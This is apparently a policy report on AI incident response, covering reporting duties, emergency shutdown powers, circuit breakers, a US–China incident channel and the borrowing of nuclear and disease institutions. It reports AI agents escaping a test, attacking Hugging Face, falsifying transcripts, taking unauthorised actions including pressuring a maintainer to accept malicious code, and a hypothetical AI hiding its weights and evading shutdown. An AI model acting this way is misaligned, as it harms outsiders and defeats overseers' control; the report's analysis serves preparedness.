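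AI incidents are also harder to investigate. The same model can respond differently to the same situation, so investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident. This makes records of the original incident more valuable, but they may be spread across a model developer, a cloud company and a reseller. Participants called for contracts that specify which supplier must give notice of an incident and what each supplier must do.

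MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports a warning that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. If so, operators will have to rely on automatic shutdown, and leaders will have to decide in the months before an incident what should trigger a shutdown.

NIST plans to update SP 800-61 and is considering splitting it in two. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems, and the other would cover misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. The second part could give victims and ordinary users much of what they now lack, although it would still be advisory. NIST also plans guidance on logs and a standing community where organisations can compare experiences and practise responding to incidents together.

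### A shared record of near misses

Government testers can also cause control incidents. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute gave agents a cybersecurity challenge, and in 10 of 122 runs they took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real projects or people. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a free software project and used false identities to press the volunteer in charge to accept it, but the volunteer refused. The institute found no resulting harm and reported the episode on 4 August.

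The institute had deliberately left the internet open for these tests, but by 1 October it had described further isolation, live monitoring and safer test designs. Eurasia Review uses the episode to argue for a short, standard record of such events that countries could exchange even if their AI laws differ. It would contain:

- the agent's assignment and the tools it had
- what the agent did or attempted beyond the assignment, and the evidence for this
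- how the operator detected and contained it
- any effect on outsiders
- the conditions under which work resumed

Officials and affected companies could receive the technical details in confidence, while the public would get a summary. The article concedes that record-keeping costs money and could burden small research teams, and suggests common templates and shared test facilities.

The larger difficulty is probably that companies have little motive to report near misses. A company that hides one is very unlikely to be found out, because there may be no victim to reveal it. Without a legal duty to report, companies would disclose mainly the near misses they did not mind making public. Engineers could still learn from those, but officials could not use them to judge how often AI agents break their limits.

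### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 and gave it 120 days to report on questions including how agencies hear about AI failures. The report is due on 1 February 2027 if the 120 days began with the announcement.

In the summer of 2026, the government depended mainly on companies' own announcements, and California's reporting law did not cover the attack on Hugging Face. The review could address this weakness. If the Force recommends only that companies report sooner, its recommendations will not cover incidents that companies have not noticed. A useful report would also name an agency to receive victims' evidence and compare it with developers' records.

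### China's emergency framework

China's response plans for AI incidents start from a general emergency law. Zhang and colleagues report that the Chinese standards committee TC260 has applied the law's four phases, from prevention to reconstruction, to AI. The United States has so far added AI to the procedures of computer security teams instead.

The American practices divide the work in much the same way, but the Chinese state can intervene without a developer's consent because it has the power to requisition equipment and give binding orders. It still relies on developers to tell it that a model has become dangerous. A local official with the power to close a data centre may not know which of its thousands of machines matter, or whether closing it would interrupt a hospital's services.

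Zhang and colleagues think developers' own frontier safety policies would help here. The tests these policies require would be part of the prevention phase, and a model crossing a danger threshold would give officials an early warning. Officials could also learn from a policy beforehand what the developer can do during the response, such as withdrawing a model from customers.

A threshold might also help because the law has no severity grades for public security incidents. Officials facing a deliberate AI attack may therefore have no set scale for deciding which level of government should take charge. They could learn from a developer's test results how capable the model was, but not how much harm it had already done.

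### Who could shut down a data centre

The American practices leave the decision to stop an agent with its operator. CISA's emergency directives bind civilian federal agencies, not private developers, and The Future Society found no federal plan for responding when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. In July the gap did little harm, because OpenAI wanted its agents stopped. If it had refused, officials would have needed another legal basis to stop them, and lawyers would have had to find one during the emergency.

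Britain has broader powers under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets the government make temporary regulations allowing officials to requisition or destroy property. The emergency must threaten serious damage, for example to human life, health services or energy supplies, and existing law must be inadequate. Ministers could probably use these powers against a data centre whose AI agents were disabling hospitals. They would have a weaker case if the agents had only broken out of a test, although the Act covers emergencies that are about to occur. The Act does not name a department to lead an AI emergency.

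In Australia, states and territories lead the response to most emergencies, but the federal government has powers over critical infrastructure. Under the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, the government can direct an operator to act during a serious incident if the operator is unwilling or unable to deal with it. The Act covers some data centres because they serve government or hold important data for other essential services. It might not cover a centre that only trained AI models.

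Neither Britain's nor Australia's powers extend to machines abroad, where companies train most frontier models. When an OpenAI agent got into the Medicare portal in June, Australian officials could have secured the portal if they had known. But they would have needed help from OpenAI or the US government to stop the agent at its source. A British or Australian plan for AI incidents therefore needs the names of people to call at each foreign developer, and an agreement with the US government about what happens if those people do not answer.

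## Proposals for a large loss of control over AI

OpenAI was able to stop its own agents in July 2026, but some researchers have planned for a full loss of control, in which people could stop the AI only at enormous sacrifice, if at all. Such an emergency has not yet happened, so the plans rely on invented scenarios and comparisons with other disasters.

### Early proposals for the US government

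In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) asked how well the federal government could detect and respond to three emergencies: an AI system escaping human control, a foreign power stealing a powerful model's weights, and users getting past a public model's safeguards to develop a biological weapon.

In the first scenario, a company uses an AI system to speed up its AI research. One generation of the system makes the work two to three times faster, and the next makes it ten times faster. Tests suggest that the new system is nearly able to deceive the scientists overseeing it and may soon be able to hack out of the company's network. The company keeps using it because a less careful rival might otherwise overtake it. Some employees are alarmed but do not know which official to tell.

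Wasil and colleagues recommended a government hotline staffed by AI security experts, regular interviews with AI developers' employees, and inspectors stationed inside the companies, like those at nuclear plants. They also proposed a new emergency unit to forecast dangerous capabilities, coordinate departments and alert national security advisers. The government would write plans for particular scenarios, define what would trigger each plan, and rehearse the plans in drills.

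The events of 2026 seem to support inspectors more strongly than a hotline. OpenAI's on-call staff did not think the agents' message board justified stopping the run, so they had no reason to call one. An inspector might have made the same mistake, but would have had no stake in finishing the test.

### The missing threshold

In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Developers' safety frameworks also differed in how to escalate a warning.

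Detection was also weak. Experts disagreed about which capabilities could lead to a loss of control and which warning signs mattered most. Developers mostly tested and monitored their own models, with few outside checks, and a model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. Anyone can also modify a downloadable model and run it unobserved. Containment measures such as firewalls and malware detection were essential but might not be enough, especially if an AI system had gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed.

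| Problem | Recommendations for developers | Recommendations for governments |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Develop standard, reliable tests | Agree with developers on a definition and warning criteria; track computing resources |
| Escalation | Write clear escalation procedures and practise them | Consider mandatory reporting; protect whistleblowers |
| Containment | Prepare fast, flexible measures and research better ones | Strengthen the protection of model weights and algorithms |

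Somebody still has to choose the threshold for bringing in the government. If the threshold were an agent leaving its test environment, officials would receive many alarms about incidents that a company could handle alone. Another possible threshold is a developer's failure to stop its agents within 24 hours of noticing them. Officials could apply this rule without understanding the agents' abilities or aims. It would have brought in the government on 20 July, a day after OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged the unusual use of internal accounts, but that would have been too late to help Hugging Face, where the attack was already over.

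### Circuit breakers and escalation

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) tries to match the response to the kind of emergency. He sets aside cases in which regaining control is impossible, since no response plan would help. He divides the rest into adversarial cases, in which an AI system deliberately works against human control, and accidental cases, in which people lose control because AI systems interact too quickly or because society has come to depend on them too heavily. For example, many agents might compete for electricity or money faster than anyone could intervene.

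For accidental cases he recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic interventions that people install beforehand and can quickly reset. For example, American stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast, and a nuclear reactor shuts down when a reading passes a safety limit. For adversarial cases he recommends escalation, in which officials take increasingly severe measures, with more senior people authorising each step, and keep them in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

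He then sorts incidents into three classes by how much disruption they justify.

| Class | Justified disruption | Circuit breakers for accidental cases | Escalation for adversarial cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No significant limits on infrastructure | Automatic kill switches; compulsory human approval | Closer monitoring; isolation of particular systems |
| 1 | Significant limits on infrastructure | National emergency shutdowns of AI systems; division of networks | Network shutdowns; denial of computing power |
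| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | Shutdown of power and production |

If the attack on Hugging Face counted as a loss of control at all, it would probably belong in Class 0, because OpenAI stopped the agents without needing restrictions on anyone else's infrastructure.

Containment only limits the damage, so responders must also remove the threat before they restore services. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI system that hides pieces of its weights on home devices, along with a program that monitors the news and restarts the system once restrictions ease. This scenario is speculative, but a restart can be dangerous for simpler reasons, as OpenAI found in July.

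Gruetzemacher suggests that officials should impose a class of measures only when the incident's damage is roughly as large as the damage the measures would do. This rule works if officials are sure what will happen. If they see only a 10 per cent chance of a harm that the measures would certainly prevent, the harm must be at least ten times the damage the measures would do to justify them.

### The cost of automatic shutdowns

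According to Gruetzemacher, developers and governments could install circuit breakers now at "relatively low political cost", because markets, reactors and power grids already use similar devices. This is plausible for a switch inside one company, since the US practices of October 2026 already recommend automatic shutdowns and a developer can introduce them without a new law.

But his circuit breakers also include the power to shut down AI systems throughout a country, which legislators would have to approve, and coordinated shutdowns in several countries, which diplomats would have to negotiate. A stock exchange can also base a halt on a price index, whereas there is no comparable measure of whether AI systems are getting out of control.

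False alarms would do further political damage. If each breaker had a 0.1 per cent chance of tripping by mistake on any given day, it would do so about once every three years.

| Illustrative shutdown | Cost of one false alarm | Average yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 rented chips for two hours | $60,000 | $22,000 |
| A country's AI data centres for a day | $500 million | $183 million |
| A country's power supply for a day | $50 billion | $18 billion |

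The last breaker would be worth having only if it prevented more than $18 billion of harm a year on average, the same as preventing one $1.8 trillion disaster a century. Gruetzemacher accepts that false alarms make circuit breakers generally unsuitable for Class 2, although he lists some for that class and would allow them in extreme cases.

He also wants a breaker to disconnect the AI system if anyone tampers with the breaker. That would stop the system from disabling its own off switch, but a human attacker could then cause an outage just by tampering with it. A hospital that relied on the system would need a way to work without it before the breaker was installed.

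### Acting before the cause is known

Responders may not know at first whether a case is accidental or adversarial. In July, OpenAI's agents coordinated without being told to, which resembles Gruetzemacher's accidental cases, but some also falsified their transcripts, which looks adversarial. Hugging Face and METR still disagreed about the agents' aims afterwards. An official probably could not have classified the attack in its first hour.

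If officials mistook a deliberate attack for an accident, they might restore services too soon. The opposite mistake might lead them to keep services off long after the danger had passed. Gruetzemacher concedes that the distinction between the two responses is underdeveloped. He leaves detection and verification out of his framework and expects a response to work even when they work poorly. Yet his most drastic measures require extremely confident verification, which he admits responders may not get quickly.

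His distinction would be more useful for deciding when to restart a system than for deciding whether to stop it. In either case, responders can begin with steps that are easy to reverse, such as pausing the agents and cutting their outside connections, and preserve the evidence. By the time they consider a restart, they should know more about the cause. This approach fails if the AI system is running something that people cannot safely interrupt, such as a power grid. The grid's operators would have to work out in advance how to run it by hand.

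### Making a shutdown bearable

Leaders who expect a network shutdown to leave cities without food may wait too long to order one. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends investing in food supplies, medicine and backup power, so that a shutdown does less harm and leaders are more willing to authorise it.

He also wants engineers to build in physical limits that even a highly intelligent system could not get around. For example, robots might stop working unless human-controlled equipment regularly renewed their permission, and staff might keep a way to shut down power stations by hand. He hopes such measures would make it possible to recover from some situations that would otherwise be irrecoverable, though they would still be extremely damaging.

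Emergency food and backup power would also be useful after a storm, but it is less clear that governments will pay for them. Gruetzemacher calls resilience "politically tractable", but also reports that no state has acted on research into feeding people after a global catastrophe. His claim that resilience would deter a hostile AI system is weaker, because it assumes that the system would weigh its chances as a cautious human enemy might. Preparation could also make leaders too willing to order a shutdown. The evacuations after Fukushima killed people who would probably have survived the radiation, so a government should count the harm from its own measures before it judges them bearable.

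### Agreements drafted before a crisis

If an AI system spread to machines in several countries, no government could stop it alone without violating other countries' sovereignty. Gruetzemacher considers international coordination one of the most significant omissions from his framework.

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, argues that the United States and China are unlikely to accept binding rules in normal times, but that a crisis could briefly make agreement possible. It therefore proposes that governments draft treaties now and keep them ready. Each draft would specify the main obligations and how to enforce them, with separate modules for different kinds of crisis. Governments would also agree on "red lines" that trigger a set procedure when someone crosses them.

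Their example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, in which governments agreed to phase down a group of gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. A US-led draft had been ready for years, so governments could move fairly quickly once they were willing. The example shows that a draft saves time, but the agreement didn't come out of a sudden emergency, and one case can't show how many other drafts governments have never used.

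Chatham House compares three crises to find out when crises lead to reform. The 2008 financial crisis hurt all the major economies, its causes were fairly clear, and central banks already had the authority to act, so substantial new rules followed. The 2017 WannaCry cyberattack infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Britain reorganised its cyber response afterwards, but little changed internationally because no institution had jurisdiction. During COVID-19, disputes over the virus's origin and over blame hindered cooperation.

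An AI emergency could easily resemble COVID-19 more than the financial crisis. If an American company's agents disabled hospitals in China, the United States would get the blame for harm to China. Three cases can't establish a general rule, but they are reason enough not to assume that a disaster would bring rivals together. Countries outside the negotiations could also suffer. The 2008 crisis affected poorer countries, but they had little influence over the rules that followed.

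Governments could also use treaties they have already joined. If an AI system helped someone spread a disease, the duty to notify WHO would still apply, and the nuclear notification convention could apply if an agent caused a radioactive release. The constitution of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, lets a country suspend international communications if it immediately informs the other members. But the notification rules would not cover an agent that stole passwords or copied itself abroad without causing disease or a radioactive release, and the right to suspend communications does not oblige anyone abroad to stop the agent.

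Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that international organisations could adapt their procedures without waiting for a treaty. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to market failures caused by AI, and the UN's digital technology office could write procedures for cross-border incidents. This would probably be quicker than negotiating a treaty, but neither body could order a company to switch off a model.

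### The US–China channel for AI incidents

The United States and China have taken a first step by planning a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. The White House announced both as President Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xinhua, China's state news agency, confirmed them in *Urgent* (2026).

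A channel between the US and Chinese governments could help keep either from mistaking an AI incident for an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who pointed out that if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure in either country, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that this was not deliberate. A phone call alone might not be enough, since a government that had ordered an attack would also call it an accident. The caller would be more convincing if it could share logs and prove that the agents had stopped.

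The Greek technology site InfoCom reported that in September the two governments gave no starting date for the channel and did not specify which incidents would justify using it or what information they would share. 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, reported in *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the negotiators had run short of time and left the specifics to November. The account wanted the negotiators to settle which incidents a country must report, how quickly, and what happens if it doesn't.

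Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected different thresholds for using the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, expected the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. If the attack on Hugging Face had hit a Chinese company, it would have met Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's.

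Triolo also argued that each government must first require its own developers to report serious incidents. A government cannot warn another about an incident it has not heard of. The channel will also need technical staff who can judge a report at any hour.

In a November speech, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and China were still establishing the channel, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Report, an Azerbaijani news agency citing the official text, added that each country would notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models. That wording does not cover a victim whose attacker is unknown. If Chinese investigators found traces of an unidentified agent, they would need a way to ask whether it was American, as Hugging Face needed to ask the frontier developers.

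The two governments confirmed 27 November for the second round of the dialogue, according to Taiwan's United Daily News. Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led the first round, and officials prepared the second through the same channels as their trade talks. This gives the dialogue senior backing, but a trade dispute could delay it. The wider politics are unpromising. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, President Trump vowed to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI, according to WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop* (2026), and the US government had just tightened its restrictions on China's remote access to advanced chips.

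Governments can also abandon a channel when they need it most. The American and Chinese armed forces have held talks under a 1998 agreement to prevent accidents at sea and in the air. The talks stopped in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. An AI channel might survive a dispute better if technical staff ran it every day and both governments agreed to keep answering it even if they suspended other talks. Triolo expects how long it lasts to depend on how well the governments protect sensitive information.

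### The misuse of emergency powers

A government that can shut down data centres and networks to stop an AI system could also use those powers to cut off its critics' communications or close a company that had displeased it. Outsiders would struggle to check its reasons, because the evidence of a loss of control would be technical and perhaps secret. Chatham House credits concentrated authority with the fast response to the 2008 financial crisis, but critics say it also entrenched the dominance of financial regulators.

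Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to set the conditions for using crisis powers in advance and to hold those who use them democratically accountable. They also want the public institutes that test AI models to have a formal role in a crisis. If an institute had to confirm the danger before a shutdown and publish its evidence afterwards, ministers would find it harder to sustain a false claim of danger. The institute's staff would need protection from dismissal by those ministers.

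Time limits are another safeguard. Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act, emergency regulations lapse unless both Houses of Parliament approve them within seven days of receiving them. Even with approval, they expire after 30 days, though ministers can issue new ones. A similar rule for AI would force the government to justify a long shutdown in public. Parliament would need a way to meet and vote without the networks the government had shut down.

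Gruetzemacher reserves Class 2 measures for the highest political authority, because they would probably disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. But he suggests that if responders cannot reach the people who control the infrastructure, they may need a procedure that defaults to a shutdown without further orders. He mentions nuclear weapons as a possible means. A storm or an ordinary cyberattack could also cut off communications, and such a default would remove the last chance to correct a false alarm. A government could reasonably authorize power station staff to disconnect their stations locally if they lose contact with it, but lost contact should hardly count as an order to shut down the whole country.

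An emergency power that officials can use only under conditions set in advance is harder to abuse than a broad one, but it covers only dangers that someone foresaw. Legislators could let officials pause a developer's agents for a day or two on fairly weak evidence, since a mistake would do limited harm. They could require much stronger evidence and a vote before anyone cut off networks or electricity.

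## When an emergency institution can be copied for AI

Most plans for AI emergencies borrow from older institutions, and borrowed institutions often fail. Political scientists call such borrowing policy transfer, which Dolowitz and Marsh (2000), in *Learning from abroad*, describe as using knowledge about policies, administrative arrangements and institutions from one political setting, past or present, to develop them in another. Stone (2003) distinguishes successful transfer from transfer that is uninformed (the borrower does not understand how the original works), incomplete (the borrower leaves out something the original depends on) or inappropriate (the two settings differ too much).

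All three mistakes are easy to make with AI. A legislator might copy WHO's 24-hour rule without realising that the clock starts only when officials finish their assessment. A reporting law like California's, which gives nobody a duty to contain the incident, would copy only part of nuclear planning. Publishing every flaw in an AI model after 45 days, as if it were ordinary software, would be inappropriate when no patch reliably fixes the problem.

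*Public Management Reform Reliable Knowledge and International Experience* reports that imported management methods often either fail or change substantially when transferred, for better or worse. It also warns that few researchers have studied such transfers, because most scholars study a single jurisdiction. People planning for AI incidents have even less evidence to draw on, since they are moving institutions from one type of danger to another as well as between countries.

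### Arguments from analogy

People often argue that an institution should be copied for AI because the dangers are equally serious. Ortega groups frontier AI development with nuclear power, aviation and high-risk biological research because the worst accidents in each could kill thousands of people within months. He acknowledges that AI systems probably did not pose such a threat in early 2025, but expects them to if recent trends continue. He concludes that the incident rules in the older fields are promising templates for AI.

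Similar death tolls are a reason to prepare equally hard for two kinds of disaster, but not a reason to expect the same procedures to work for both. An earthquake and an epidemic can each kill thousands of people, but quarantine helps only with the epidemic.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The same differences between the two technologies recur across these works: software is harder to monitor than uranium, private companies lead AI development, AI changes quickly, and governments do not agree about its dangers the way they agreed about the bomb's after Hiroshima. Many of the works therefore advise against simply copying the International Atomic Energy Agency.

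Hatz still defends comparing AI to nuclear technology, because the comparison can supply useful concepts, draw attention to past failures and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. For example, the Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put nuclear technology under international control. One study in the review concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Although software has little in common with uranium, this is a useful warning for anyone designing an international AI emergency body.

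AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI is a general-purpose technology and that the nuclear analogy encourages false hopes of controlling who has powerful models. This is a strong objection to copying non-proliferation treaties, but it matters less for emergency planning, since a 24-hour contact point or a yearly exercise can work for a general-purpose technology too.

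*Analysis of key AI analogies* examines seven analogies and warns that relying on any single one can lead to blind spots and overconfidence. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) chooses a governance model according to the features of the AI. Nuclear-style international governance may suit AI that is dangerous, expensive to acquire and dependent on physical assets that officials can monitor. For AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain, the rules for genetic engineering may be a better guide. By this reasoning, a model kept in a frontier developer's data centre and one that anyone can download might need different institutions, even if the same company trained both.

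The same approach works for emergency institutions. The older systems succeeded under particular conditions, and seven of these seem to matter most for AI.

### Visibility and speed

Emergency institutions need a signal that outsiders can detect. Swedish instruments detected Chernobyl's fallout, and a doctor can notice a new disease without the government's help. AI incidents are harder to detect. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the originals in place, so even the owner may notice nothing. The victim of an attack carried out with AI sees an intrusion but may not know that AI was involved. In a control incident, outsiders see nothing until the agent reaches their systems.

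Sidhu and colleagues point out that cloud providers, partner companies and application makers may each see some signs of an incident, but none can see them all. News reports are a slow substitute. In the self-driving car data that Abraham and colleagues used, the average reporting delay was 170 days.

Some of the researchers in Hatz's review suggest monitoring chips, because they are physical objects and few companies make them. But chips are not radioactive, so they are harder to find than uranium, and knowing where they are does not reveal what an agent running on them is doing. A register of chips could help officials find the right data centre in an emergency, but it would not detect the emergency.

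The response also has to be faster than the spread. If the number of affected people or machines doubles every *d* hours and containment takes *t* hours, the number grows by a factor of 2 raised to the power *t*/*d* before containment. An outbreak that doubles weekly and takes a week to contain will only double. OpenAI took five and a half hours to begin stopping its test runs after the alert of 19 July. In that time, an agent that doubled the number of machines it controlled every hour would end up with about 45 times as many.

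Malicious software can spread like that, although OpenAI's agents did not. Chatham House reports that during the WannaCry attack of 2017, some British hospital trusts shut down their systems as a precaution because central advice had not reached them early enough. An independent researcher stopped the spread on the evening of the attack by buying a domain name, but defenders cannot count on finding such a simple way to stop other attacks.

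An automatic shutdown could be fast enough to stop an agent running on its operator's own machines, but no response, however fast, can get a model's weights back after a thief has copied them to a private server.

### Reserves and legal power

A reserve is most useful if it keeps its value and works against several threats, as masks and vaccine platforms do. Chips, experts and tools for finding software flaws are less dependable, so the most durable reserves for AI incidents are fairly ordinary things such as clean backups, spare computers, radios and paper records. A hospital can use these to restore its services after any kind of AI incident or a power failure, but they can't reverse the theft of a model's weights.

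Somebody must also have legal power over the source of the danger. Nuclear regulators have this power, but WHO and most computer emergency teams depend on cooperation. Cooperation was enough in July because OpenAI wanted its agents stopped.

Legislators could meet this condition most easily for control incidents, because a frontier developer has an address, managers and a known set of machines. It is much harder to meet for downloaded copies of a model or for someone who steals weights while working for a foreign government.

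### Practice, protection and adaptation

Responders need small incidents or exercises to keep their skills. Computer emergency teams learn by handling real attacks, while nuclear operators learn through exercises. Attacks carried out with AI will probably give existing cyber teams plenty of practice. No frontier developer has confirmed a theft of model weights, so teams would have to rehearse for one, although they can learn some of the same skills by responding to ordinary data thefts.

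Control incidents may already be frequent enough for a shared response team to gain experience quickly. Four developers disclosed roughly 30 cases between July and October 2026, or about one every four days. A team that helped with all of them would see cases at that rate, while each developer on its own would see one about every 16 days. Near misses could provide more lessons, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting them in AI, unlike in older high-risk industries.

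Those who report incidents also need protection. WHO normally keeps a country's first notice confidential, and computer emergency teams leave out victims' names. A developer has more to lose by reporting that its agents attacked someone else than by reporting that its model was stolen or misused, because in the second case it can present itself as a victim. New laws could increase the risk of reporting such attacks. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a draft American law, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

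Liability would compensate victims and encourage care, but it could also encourage secrecy. Suppose disclosing an incident would cost a company $50 million, and there is a 40 per cent chance that others would discover it if the company hid it. Hiding it would save the company money on average unless being caught cost more than $125 million. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would hardly affect that decision. Legislators could make concealment much more expensive than the incident itself, or reduce the damages for companies that notify victims promptly.

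Older institutions work best against threats that do not adapt to the response, such as radiation. Human attackers adapt, and AI agents may too.

A nuclear plant can publish the readings at which it declares an emergency. If an AI company announced that it would stop any agent that opened 100 outside connections, an attacker could tell the agent to open only 99. Some triggers for AI incidents therefore need to stay secret or change often, and testers should regularly try to evade them. Secret triggers are harder for the public to check, so an outside inspector would need to see them.

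### How the conditions apply to each kind of incident

| Condition | Older systems | Attack on an AI system | Attack carried out with AI | Control incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can see a signal | Yes for radiation, usually for disease | Rarely, if a thief copies weights | They see the attack, but perhaps not the AI | Only if the agent reaches them |
| The response is faster than the spread | Sometimes for disease, rarely for computer worms | Not once a thief has the weights | Uncertain | Possible with automatic shutdown |
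| A reserve lasts and serves several threats | Yes for masks and vaccine platforms | Backups help, but cannot recover weights | Backups and offline procedures help | Backups and offline procedures help |
| A named official has legal power over the source | Yes for nuclear plants, no for WHO | Not over a foreign thief | Not over downloaded copies | Possible, but missing in the United States |
| Events or exercises keep skills alive | Yes for computer teams and nuclear plants | Mainly through exercises | Yes | Yes, if developers share cases |
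| People who report have protection | Partly | Partly | Partly | Weak |
| The threat does not adapt | True of radiation, partly true of viruses | No | No | Not reliably |

These ratings are judgements, and a single law or technical advance could change several of them. The ratings suggest that planners should borrow different parts from different institutions. For control incidents, planners could copy the nuclear system's emergency classes and joint exercises, because there are few frontier developers and their locations are known. They would also need inspectors or monitors inside the companies to replace the outside signal. Computer emergency teams are the natural model for attacks carried out with AI. Weight theft meets the fewest conditions, so governments would probably gain more from helping developers prevent it than from planning a response.

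### The 7-1-7 target and the incidents of 2026

The table applies the 7-1-7 target for disease outbreaks to AI incidents, with two substitutions. It uses containment in place of the early actions, because no AI company has published dates for all of them, and it counts notice to the victim as notification.

| Incident | Detection within 7 days | Notification within 1 day | Response within 7 days |
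|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face, seen by the victim | Met: 11 to 13 July, 2 days | Unclear: police informed by 16 July | Access cut by 13 July; other dates incomplete |
| Escape of OpenAI's agents, seen by OpenAI | Missed: 8 to 19 July, 11 days | Met: Hugging Face told on 20 July | Missed: last related model shut down on 29 July |
| Earliest breach in Anthropic's first review | Missed: April to late July, at least 12 weeks | Unknown | Unknown |
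| Access to Australia's Medicare portal | Unknown | Unknown, but 84 days for both steps together | Unknown |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | Missed: 72 days | Unknown | Unknown |

The Medicare case must have missed at least one target, because detection and notification together took 84 days instead of the eight allowed. Outsiders cannot tell which step caused the delay without knowing when OpenAI first noticed the incident.

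The attack on Hugging Face would meet the detection target if measured by when Hugging Face noticed it, but miss it if measured by when OpenAI did. A record by any source counts as detection, so Hugging Face's quick discovery would be enough, even though OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack for another week. An AI version should record separately when the victim noticed the harm and when the operator recognised its own agent.

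It is also hard to decide when an AI incident begins, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem. An epidemic begins with its first patient, but the July incident could have begun with the unauthorised message board in May, the escape on 8 July or the attack on 11 July. If it began with the message board, OpenAI may have met the detection target in May, and the main failure was that the warning did not reach the right people.

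Notification is the hardest step to score because no authority was responsible for receiving such notices in July. The list also omits undiscovered incidents, so any average based on it would make detection look faster than it is.

When a target is set in days, a harmful delay can still count as a success. OpenAI's agents began targeting the company's internal networks on 13 July, and a monitoring tool flagged them on 19 July, one day inside the seven-day limit for detection. Responders began stopping the runs the same day, apparently well ahead of the seven-day target for a response, but the agents had already taken control of a research cluster.

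The deadline for pausing an agent after an alert should therefore be set in minutes, as in OpenAI's new 30-minute rule. Deadlines for finding hidden incidents and telling the people affected can still be set in days. For example, a seven-day target would have exposed the long delays at Anthropic, but a 30-minute rule would not have, because no alert had sounded.

### Existing agencies or a new one

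An agency would need to set these deadlines and check whether companies met them. Governments could give the job to existing agencies, which already have staff, offices and legal powers, or create a new one with more knowledge of AI.

The response to the 2008 financial crisis is evidence for using existing agencies. Chatham House concludes that crisis governance works best when it can use existing institutions, experts and monitoring systems. Even the Financial Stability Board, which governments created after the crisis, succeeded an earlier forum.

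Reorganisation can also damage an agency that already works. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States merged 22 agencies into the Department of Homeland Security. FEMA lost its independence and some of its preparedness work. It was heavily criticised for its response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005, and Congress returned preparedness work to it the next year. The merger was only one reason for the poor response, but a similar reorganisation for AI could distract CISA at a bad time. CISA has recently lost staff and would need more people before it took on more duties.

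A new emergency body can work well soon after it opens when it builds on existing organisations. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had only recently opened when it coordinated the response to WannaCry, and Chatham House credits its technical credibility with making this possible. The centre combined existing government cyber teams inside GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The first computer emergency team also started quickly because it could join an existing university institute.

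A new body may also be more independent. After Fukushima, Japan moved nuclear regulation from the ministry that promoted nuclear power to a new authority. The same concern applies to the US Commerce Department, which promotes American business. Its agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a large customer of the chip maker Nvidia, for suspected smuggling. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the case went to the Justice Department after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents. Commerce says it followed proper procedure, but the public might still doubt the independence of an AI emergency unit that answered to the department.

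Three proposals in Congress would nevertheless put a new AI regulator there, according to Hashim and colleagues. All three would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, while the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies, where they could see what outsiders can't.

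The SAFE AI Act would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders to halt dangerous AI almost as soon as the act became law, but most of its other measures would take effect 18 months later. If it became law in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. Until then, the secretary could order a halt without the evaluators who might show whether one was necessary. Congress could reduce that risk by having the evaluators start earlier.

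Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a separate Department of Artificial Intelligence and a ban on superintelligence (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). The House bill would pause advanced AI development until the department was fully staffed and had set its safety rules (The Standard, *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*). The pause would generally cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations.

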